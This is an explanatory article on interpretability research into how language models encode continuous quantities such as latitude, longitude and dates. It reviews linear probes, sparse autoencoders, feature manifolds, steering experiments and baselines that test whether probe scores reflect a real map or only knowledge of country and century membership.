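# How language models represent continuous quantities such as place, date and magnitude

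## Activations, linear probes and sparse dictionaries

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. People often write about quantities that vary by degree, such as a city's latitude, a song's release year or a person's age. Researchers can recover many such quantities, including places and dates, from the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, often with only a weighted sum of those numbers. It is much less clear what this implies about how the model stores the quantities.

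A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the Llama-2 models, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. Most studies take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

An activation is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one per entry. Multiplying each entry of an activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which measures how far the point lies along the direction. All the combinations of a few directions make up a subspace, so two directions span a plane. An older technique, the static word embedding, gives each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur together. "Paris" therefore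 gets the same vector in a sentence about Texas as in one about France.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear regression from activations to a known quantity. To probe for latitude, a researcher runs the names of several thousand places through the model, saves the activation at the last token of each name, and fits one weight per entry. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used the standard form, ridge regression:

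$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation for one place, and $Y$ holds the true values, with two columns if the probe predicts both latitude and longitude. The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights. The researcher chooses the penalty's strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation. The probe's prediction for a new place is that place's activation multiplied by $\hat{W}$.

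The penalty matters because thousands of free weights can fit a small dataset perfectly whatever the model represents. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a ridge probe to 26 magnitudes in activations of 4,096 entries and got a perfect score at every layer, which made the score useless for choosing a layer. The scores worth having come from items that the probe did not see during fitting. The usual one is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts:

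$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

On the R² scale, a perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. Most studies choose their test items at random. A harder test holds out a whole block, such as every item from one country or century, and measures how well the probe places items from a part of the range it wasn't trained on.

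Many studies also report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order and can differ considerably from R². For example, if ages range from 0 to 99 in whole years and are all equally common, their variance is about 833. A probe that overestimates every age by 20 years has a rank correlation of 1, but its mean squared error is 400, so its R² is 1 − 400/833, or about 0.52.

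Neither score shows that the model uses the quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the information their probes decode may have no effect on the model's output. Testing this requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation and checks whether the output changes to match.

### Features as directions

Why would anyone expect a weighted sum to work? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

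$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

One argument that models store features along directions is that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick up a feature stored this way in a single step.

A "feature" is loosely a unit of what a model represents, but the term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the third without committing to it. The choice of definition rarely matters much for a property that is either present or absent, such as "this text is in French", but it matters a good deal for age. A model could store age as one direction scaled by the number of years, but it could also store it in other ways.

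Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, later wrote in *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, that the original definition had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper. It allows a feature to fill a plane or trace a curve, provided that the curve adds to the rest of the activation as a direction would.

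A related hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, which means that reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours.

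Interference between features can make a linear probe fail even when the activations still contain the information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent on-or-off features share a single axis, one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. No linear probe can get an R² above 0.5 for either feature. If each feature is on 1% of the time, adding a nonlinear step that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second raises R² to 0.99. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the same caution about probing in general.

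### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher already has labels for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained, the loss for an activation $x$ comes to

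$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - (Dz + b)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(x - b) + c\big)$$

The encoder, on the right, turns the activation into a list of strengths $z$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no strength is negative. The decoder rebuilds $x$ by multiplying each column of $D$ by the matching strength and adding the results. The constants $b$ and $c$ are offsets. The first term of the loss grows with the reconstruction error. The second is proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Some later designs drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

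Bricken and colleagues applied the method to 8 billion activations, each with 512 entries, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 columns. They called the columns features, but took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Shi and colleagues prefer to call the strengths "latents", because a match with the model's own features still has to be established. "Atom", the sparse coding term for a column of the dictionary, is similarly neutral.

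An atom is a single direction with a strength that cannot go below zero. Continuous quantities are often not represented this way. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes the shapes to expect: a curve through activation space for a quantity that runs along an interval, such as a year; a loop for a quantity that repeats, such as the day of the week; and a sheet for a position on a map. These curves and surfaces are called feature manifolds.

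A manifold's intrinsic dimension is how many numbers fix a position on it, one for a year and two for a place. Its embedding dimension is how many directions of activation space it occupies, which can be larger if the manifold bends and twists. A corkscrew, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 3. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that a model represents its count of the characters in a line, a single number, on a curve that occupies about six directions.

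Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways that a dictionary whose atoms are straight directions could rebuild a curve, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* In compact capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the subspace that contains the curve, and changing the atoms' strengths rebuilds every point. In tiling, each atom responds to only part of the range, and neighbouring atoms take over from one another along the curve. Trained dictionaries tend to cut continuous quantities into intervals, as in tiling.

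### Four codes for age

An artificial example shows how little we can conclude from a good probe score. Suppose a model stores whole-number ages from 0 to 99, all equally common, and the activation holds nothing else. All the directions below have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Here are four ways to store the age *a*.

*A line.* The activation is *a* times a single direction. Measuring along that direction returns the age exactly, so R² is 1.

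The ages lie on a half circle in a plane, with age $a$ at coordinates $\cos(\pi a/100)$ and $\sin(\pi a/100)$. Each age has its own point, so no information is lost. The best linear probe puts every age in the right order but cannot undo the curve, so it predicts 9 for a newborn and 90 for a 99-year-old. Its R² is 0.986.

In the ten-bin case, the model has ten directions, one per decade of life, and switches on whichever applies. The best probe gives each direction the average age in its bin (4.5 for the first, 14.5 for the second, and so on), so all its error comes from differences within bins. Ten consecutive ages have a variance of 8.25, about one hundredth of the total variance of 833, so R² is 0.99. Yet the activations for 40 and 49 are identical, so no method could tell them apart.

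Suppose a model represents age by its two digits. Ten directions stand for the tens digit and ten for the units digit, with one of each switched on (a one-hot code). The probe gives the tens directions weights of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and the units directions weights of 0 to 9, so for age 47 it adds 40 and 7. R² is again 1, although no direction in the model stands for age. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found a similar arrangement in two real models, which hold the digits of a number separately, each on its own circle.

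So we can't tell from a high R² which code the model uses. We also can't use R² to rank codes by how much information they preserve, since the bins get a higher R² than the curve even though they lose the last digit of every age and the curve loses nothing.

Predicting the activations from the quantity is more informative than predicting the quantity from the activations, as an ordinary probe does. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares a flat code with a curved one. The ordinary probe scores well on both, but the reverse regression distinguishes them. For each of the four codes for age, the last column of the table gives the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of age predicts.

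| Code for age | Directions used | R², activation to age | Rank correlation | R², age to activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half circle | 2 | 0.986 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ten bins | 10 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.11 |
| Two one-hot digits | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

The line and the digits, which an ordinary probe cannot distinguish, have reverse scores at opposite ends of the range. Most of the variance in real activations has nothing to do with age, so a researcher would have to isolate the relevant subspace before the reverse score was informative.

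The example raises two questions that recur below. The first is whether a continuous quantity held in a few dimensions is one feature or many. The half circle could count as a single two-dimensional feature, as two one-dimensional features that vary together, or as a hundred neighbouring directions, and the probe's results are equally consistent with all three descriptions.

The second question is whether the intervals that a dictionary finds in a real model are present in the model or introduced by the method. A sparse autoencoder trained on the ten-bin code should return atoms for ranges of ages, because the model stores ranges. One trained on the half circle may also return atoms for ranges of ages, even though the model has no boundaries there.

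## Reading places and dates from activations with linear probes

Gurnee and Tegmark designed their 2023 study around a dispute over whether language models learn only an enormous number of correlations between words from text, or also form a compact model of the world that the words describe. They took the second view literally and tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Much of the later work on places and dates, including work that rejects their interpretation, uses their datasets or starts from their scores.

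### Six datasets of names

The study used 186,669 names and headlines in six datasets. Three cover places in the world, the United States and New York City. The other three cover the years historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of New York Times headlines. The world places came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, because a model may have read little about it.

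They also tried to stop the probes from succeeding for trivial reasons. About a quarter of the world names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these like "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token, where they took the activation, would not be the name of a state. When they split the names into training and test sets, they kept all the buildings of one complex, such as an airport, in the same set, and did the same for all the works of one artist or author.

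They then ran every name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and through six smaller Pythia models, and fitted a separate ridge probe at each layer. The table gives R² on the test items for the layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Dataset | Names | Range | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Whole world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
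| US places | 29,997 | 48 states and Washington, D.C. | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | One city | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Died 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the world map is easy to recognise but coarse. The scores rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. The Llama-2 models did much better than the Pythia models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because they were trained on more text, 2 trillion tokens against 300 billion. The New York City dataset had the lowest scores but gained the most from model size in relative terms. Gurnee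 and Tegmark suggested that a large enough model might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

### How much the spelling gives away

Places and dates can be partly predicted from the spelling of a name, without a language model. For example, a place whose name ends in "-grad" is probably not in Brazil. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how well spelling alone predicts coordinates and dates on the same six datasets. Its baseline counts every run of two to four characters in a name and learns to predict the coordinate or date from those counts, using the same training and test items as the original probes. The last two columns below give the share of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score that the Llama-2 probes close, or (probe R² − spelling R²) / (1 − spelling R²).

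| Dataset | R² from spelling | Share covered, 7B | Share covered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The activations clearly add information beyond the letters for five of the datasets, but they may add none for New York City. The 95% interval for the spelling score there runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the 70B probe's score of 0.36, and the 7B probe's score is below the interval. Names of places in the city often contain a borough or a number, and larger models may only be making better use of these. This dataset therefore gives little support to the suggestion about city maps. The spelling scores are also minimums, because a better method might extract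 more information from the same letters.

### Tests of linearity and robustness

To check whether a weighted sum was enough, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted a neural-network probe with 256 neurons, which can fit curved relationships as well. Across three Llama-2 models and six datasets, it never raised R² by more than 0.02, and it scored lower than the linear probe in half of the 18 comparisons. Such a network can reproduce any weighted sum exactly, so the lower scores must come from the fitting, probably from overfitting.

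"Language Models Represent Space and Time" presents its probing result as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The result supports only the weaker claim about decodability, because a linear probe can also read a curved code well. The code for age is a half-circle, yet a neural network could have gained at most 0.014 over the linear probe.

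Next they varied the text before the name. Neither asking for the place's latitude and longitude nor hinting that it was in the United States or New York made much difference to the scores. The model seems to compute a location whenever it processes a place name, even if the text doesn't ask for one. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores surprisingly much, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. For headlines, adding a full stop and taking the activation there improved the scores, which suggests that the model collects information about a sentence at its closing punctuation.

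A latitude probe could also score well by combining one direction for the latitudes of cities with an unrelated one for the latitudes of lakes. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any items of one type, then tested them on that type. For each name, they measured the proximity error, the fraction of other names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out a type raised the error from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and left it at 0.149 for historical figures. The error rose more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation stayed high. These types have different typical dates, so a probe fitted without one of them can put its items in the right order but date them too early or too late.

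The probes mostly generalize from one type of entity to another. They generalize less well to countries left out of their training data, but still do better than chance.

The last of these tests limited how much the probe could memorise. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to only a few of the activations' leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They concluded that place and date account for enough of the variance to show up in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs its many other weights to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. The rank correlation could also rise faster if the model represents these quantities along a bent curve, because measuring along the curve's longest direction gives the right order but the wrong spacing.

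### Space neurons, time neurons and steering

None of these tests involves the model's output, so Gurnee and Tegmark also studied individual neurons. Each layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, and each neuron reads the activation through one set of weights and writes back to it through another. Both sets are directions in activation space, so researchers can compare them with a probe's direction. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights closely matched a probe and found several that tracked location or date across all the types of item in a dataset. In Llama-2-7B, neuron 3610 in layer 19 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The model acquired these neurons by learning to predict the next token, without being given labels for location or date.

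They then tested the effect of changing that neuron. They gave the model a sentence saying that a work by a particular artist "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the digit for the decade. They set the neuron to a series of fixed values and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Changing this one neuron was enough to change the predicted decade for a famous song, film and book. They repeated the test on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

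In a further experiment, they set a neuron to zero and listed the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. With one space neuron switched off, the probability of "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes fell about sevenfold. For neuron 3610, the token being predicted in eight of the ten worst cases was part of a title or a name, and in only two was it part of a year. The neuron affects stated dates, but it evidently contributes to other predictions too. Since the lists contain only the worst cases, they don't show how much any of these neurons matters on average.

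In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) also tested whether two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, use their spatial representations. Intervening on these representations affected both next-word prediction and performance on a task that depends on geographic information.

Modell ran a much larger test on dates, also in Llama-2-7B. Modell first estimated a curve in three dimensions that the activations follow as the release year changes. For each of 1,400 works, Modell then added a large multiple of the vector for a target year between 1950 and 2020 to the activation at the end of the title, and measured how often the model completed a sentence with a year within two years of the target. The intervention worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, and its success varied a lot with the target year. Except for targets in the 1950s, it hardly affected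 the model's ability to complete the sentence with a year.

The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, yet a linear probe can read the date just as well in those later layers. Later tokens have most likely already copied the date from the title, so changing it there makes no difference. In any case, a probe can score well at a layer where the model no longer uses the information being read.

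### An axis from a few examples

Probing and steering both need a model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to their models seldom provide. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked with commercial text embeddings instead. A text embedding is a single vector that a provider returns for a whole text. The method fits no weights. The researcher picks a few pairs of seed texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as an early and a late speech, and adds up the differences between their vectors $p$ and $q$ to get an axis $d$. The score of any other text is the cosine of the angle between its vector $c$ and the axis:

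$$d = \sum_{(p,q)} (p - q), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{c \cdot d}{\|c\|\,\|d\|}$$

They scored the resulting order by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

With three seed pairs, the embedding model voyage-lite-01 ordered State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 with a τ of 0.79, and OpenAI's ada-002 scored 0.59. This test covered only about thirty speeches, six of which were seeds. A larger test used newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025, averaged by day. Feuerstein and colleagues compared random seeds sorted into early and late with random seeds left unsorted. The sorted seeds gave much higher correlations, so the direction of time runs through the whole period and does not depend on its two ends.

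But the axis worked well only for dates between or near the seeds. For dates further out in either direction, the scores stopped following the calendar. Feuerstein and colleagues concluded that the axis reflects the changing content of the news and is not a universal axis of time. For instance, an axis that runs from lockdowns in 2020 to the war in Ukraine in 2022 would be little help in dating an article from 2025. A random split into training and test items also checks only this kind of interpolation, since nearly every test item has training items on both sides of it.

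For places, an axis from two seed pairs in Google's text-embedding-004 gave a τ of 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

Feuerstein and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings represent longitude as a circle. They divided the world's best-known cities into three stretches and ordered the cities within each. From Manhattan east to Budapest, τ was 0.788. From Budapest to Tokyo it was 0.451, a lower score that they attributed to cities lying close together. From Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, where longitude jumps from +180° to −180°, it was 0.848. They suggested that the model may represent longitude as a circle.

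This test is too weak to show that the cities form a circle. Good ordering within each stretch shows only that each stretch has a direction, and three straight lines at unrelated angles would produce the same result. The texts also included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so on the Pacific stretch, separating the countries of Asia and Oceania from those of the Americas would be enough to produce a high correlation. The result also comes from only one embedding model. A direct test would project all the cities onto a single plane and check whether they go around it in order, with the two ends meeting. Feuerstein and colleagues say they are working on a circular projection.

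### Models from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiments on all six datasets with a recent model, so the Llama-2 figures describe systems now more than three years old. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reproduced the results for world places and historical figures, but again on Llama-2, to compare them with static word embeddings. Studies of newer models have addressed somewhat different questions.

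*The Other Mind* (2025) probed ten models, including members of the Llama and Qwen families, for the distances between years. Early layers represented years mainly as numbers, with the distances between them on a logarithmic scale. Deeper layers also represented each year's distance from a reference time, and in the Qwen models the numerical distance faded as the distance from the reference time appeared. A model can therefore represent a date differently at different layers, even if a probe can read the date at all of them.

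*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained models, including LLaMA-3.2-1B, on descriptions of where places lie relative to their neighbours. A linear probe could recover the places' coordinates, though a neural network was more accurate. A linear probe for the distance between two places had an R² of only 0.20. This low score is weak evidence about how well the model represents positions, because distance depends on the squares of the differences between coordinates. No weighted sum of two positions can reproduce it, even if the model represents both positions perfectly.

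In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe given locations in Los Angeles and London. Before fine-tuning, two of the three did worse than a description picked at random from the dataset, and the third did only slightly better. After fine-tuning on Airbnb listings, all three did much better, and layer-by-layer probes gave results consistent with a spatially organised representation. Those probes are not directly comparable with the ones on Llama-2 because of the fine-tuning, but the poor results before it fit with the weak New York scores. Fine detail within a city is much harder to find in these models than the layout of the world.

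Outside researchers can test only the behaviour of closed models. *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether models can connect GPS coordinates with places. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81% of the time and the city 13% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the 14 models on both, scored 97% and 23%.

### What a random network can do

An untrained network is a useful control because anything a probe can read from it did not come from training. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) fitted a ridge probe to predict the latitude and longitude of street intersections in Manhattan. R² was 0.988 on intersections left out of the probe's training data, and still 0.534 when the same architecture had random weights.

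Theory predicts scores this high or higher. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* proves that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of an input from a large enough set of random nonlinear functions of that input. In a simulation, points in a square were passed through fixed random functions and then through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the points' positions almost perfectly. The probe was no more informative about geometry after training. Two trained networks both had a probe R² of 1.000, but a linear function of position accounted for 99% of the variance in one network's activations and only 78% in the other's. The difference between the networks was a penalty on large weights during training.

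The simulated network's input was computed directly from the position, whereas a language model receives only a name. A random function can't turn the letters of "Ouagadougou" into a latitude, except through the kind of clue that the spelling baseline already measures. So for world places, the high scores are good evidence that training put location information into the activations in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but they don't show how the model arranges that information.

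Modell searched for the smooth functions of date or location that a weighted sum of the activations predicts best, rather than fixing the year or the latitude as the target in advance. For release dates in Llama-2-7B, the best function was almost exactly the year itself. For places in the United States, the best function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. Many other functions could also be read from the activations. After a rotation that favours functions close to zero over most of their range, the leading date functions each corresponded to roughly one decade, and many of the location functions corresponded to single states. Because the rotation was designed to find such localised functions, decades and states are only one of many ways to describe the same subspace.

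Gurnee and Tegmark had made a similar conjecture, that the model's own coordinates form a hierarchical mesh in which each place or date is a combination of the nearest reference points at several scales. They proposed looking for it with sparse autoencoders.

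## Is it a map, or knowledge of countries and centuries?

A linear probe can produce a good map of the world even if the model's activations encode only which country each place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection to their own results. They expected Llama-2 to have a separate, almost perpendicular direction for each country, switched on when a place is in that country and off otherwise. A probe could add these directions together, weighting each by its country's latitude. Every town would then land at the centre of its country, and the arrangement of the countries would come entirely from the latitudes the researcher supplied.

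### Three invented countries

Suppose the country of Arden has towns at latitudes 7, 10 and 13, Boral has towns at 27, 30 and 33, and Cassia has towns at 47, 50 and 53. The model has three perpendicular directions, one per country, and activates the direction for the country each town is in. The best probe gives the directions weights of 10, 30 and 50. The total variance in latitude is 272.7, and differences between countries make up 266.7 of it, so R² is 0.98.

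These activations don't put Boral between the other two countries, because the three points are equally far apart. If the researcher swapped the latitudes of Boral and Cassia by mistake, the probe would fit the wrong map just as well.

Leaving a country out of the fit exposes the problem. A ridge probe fitted on Arden and Boral alone, with a constant term and a very small penalty, gives the Cassia direction no weight because that direction is absent from its data. It therefore predicts 20 for every town in Cassia, which is the average latitude of the towns it was fitted on. If the model had stored latitude along a single direction, a probe fitted the same way would have got all three towns right.

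Intermediate codes are also possible. If the model has a fourth direction for a northern continent that contains both Boral and Cassia, the probe assigns part of Boral's latitude to the continent and predicts 23.3 for Cassia. That is on the correct side of the average but far short of 50, although the model still stores only membership.

### Leaving out a country or a century

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this kind of test on all six datasets, leaving out one block at a time. The table shows the average proximity error for Llama-2-70B, where chance is 0.5.

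| Dataset | Block left out | Error with block included | Error with block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubled but stayed well below chance. In Gurnee and Tegmark's plots, the missing countries tended to lie in the right direction from the average of the training places, but not at the right distance. They took this as weak evidence that the probe reads something the model has learned about position, and memorises only the conversion into degrees. They conceded that it does not rule out membership features, which might form a hierarchy with boundaries that differ from national ones. For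 example, membership in the invented continent moves the prediction for Cassia in the right direction without any map.

The results for dates are harder to explain by century membership alone. If Llama-2 had one unrelated direction per century, a probe fitted without the fifteenth century would predict the average date for everyone who died in it, and the error would rise sharply. The error hardly rose, so the activations for neighbouring centuries must have something in common.

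Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that models represent places in a hierarchical mesh, with each place a combination of its nearest reference points. Such a mesh would be something between a map and a list of memberships. With reference points at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, a town at latitude 15 would have a strength of 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second, and a probe with weights of 10, 30 and 50 would return 15. The probe would supply the latitudes of the reference points, but the strengths would record where a town lies between them and which points are neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark expected larger models to have more reference points and finer scales, such as neighbourhoods within cities, but they did not test the conjecture.

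### Maps from word statistics

Researchers had drawn rough maps from text before large language models existed. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the relative positions of cities from statistics about how people use the cities' names. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did the same for Middle-earth, using only the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings, did about as well as the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, often close enough to identify the continent but not much more. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the poor results to the models' small size, since the largest had only 345 million parameters.

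In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) probed many families of models on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and found that R² rose steadily with the number of parameters. But the errors also became more unequal between countries as models grew. Places were somewhat easier to locate if their country's name appeared often in the training text, whereas a place's own population made no difference.

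Critics argued that none of this amounts to a map. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Gurnee and Tegmark that text about Texas mentions Dallas and Austin together, so a correlation between language and location is to be expected. The reply also includes a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The published map put several North American cities in the Atlantic, so if the model really used those positions, it should misjudge the distances from those cities to others. Davis bet that it wouldn't. Testing whether the model uses these positions is a good idea, but this test assumes that the model itself misplaces the cities, when the error may come only from the probe.

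Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, fed an untrained network noisy coordinates of places, mixed with many irrelevant numbers. A linear probe on its activations still recovered a rough map. As with the other random networks, the positions were already in the input. Extending the argument to Llama-2 requires assuming that ordinary text ties names closely enough to locations, and static word embeddings can test that assumption directly.

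### Static vectors on the same places and people

Barenholtz ran that test on the world places and historical figures, and substantially revised the study in October 2026. For multi-word names, Barenholtz averaged the word vectors. Three sets of static embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 on coordinates and 0.79 on year of death.

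The averaged vectors are a weak baseline. On places, they do no better than the 0.61 that Garg obtained from the spelling of the names. One reason is that names can be ambiguous, as with the two cities called Paris. To avoid this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word, so each Paris has its own. The table compares the representations on the places and people that have an article vector.

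| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
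| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For dates, the article vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B in R². For places, they match Pythia-2.8B in R² but have twice its median error. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia probably locates most places fairly well and a few very badly, while the article vectors locate all places only roughly. Llama-2-7B is ahead on both measures for places, with a median error less than a third that of the article vectors.

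The article vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Each is already tied to the right Paris, while the model must work out from the name which one is meant. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place dataset. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that word associations can support a high probe score, not as a fair competitor. Combining the parts of a name isn't enough to explain the language model's lead. Averaging Llama-2's input vectors over all the tokens of a name gave an R² of only 0.53 to 0.60 on coordinates, so most of the gain comes from later processing.

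To find which words could carry a location, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of place names at each edge of the map. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those further west were closer to the names of American universities. "Dengue" was among the words for the south. A probe can combine many such clues, even though none of them is a coordinate. When Barenholtz removed the directions that country names span, R² for latitude fell by 0.095, about three times the fall for matched random words. Most of the signal remained, so it is evidently spread over a large vocabulary.

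### How far the country alone gets

Predicting each place's position as the average for its country's training places gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The same method applied to the century in which each person died gives 1.00 after rounding. Barenholtz included these group-mean baselines to show how little variance is left for anything finer to explain. For latitude, a perfect map would beat the country baseline by only 0.04, and Llama-2-7B scores below both.

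To measure accuracy within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true positions, then correlated what was left. The correlations for Llama-2-7B were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, against 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation had a correlation above 0.12 on the full set of figures. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting items into the right country or century.

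How low a correlation should count as evidence for that view? Even a model with a perfectly smooth timeline would order people poorly within a century if its typical error was about a century. Suppose a probe has a score of $R^2$, its errors are independent and equally large everywhere, and a share $w$ of the variance lies within groups. The expected correlation within groups is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 w}{R^2 w + 1 - R^2}}$$

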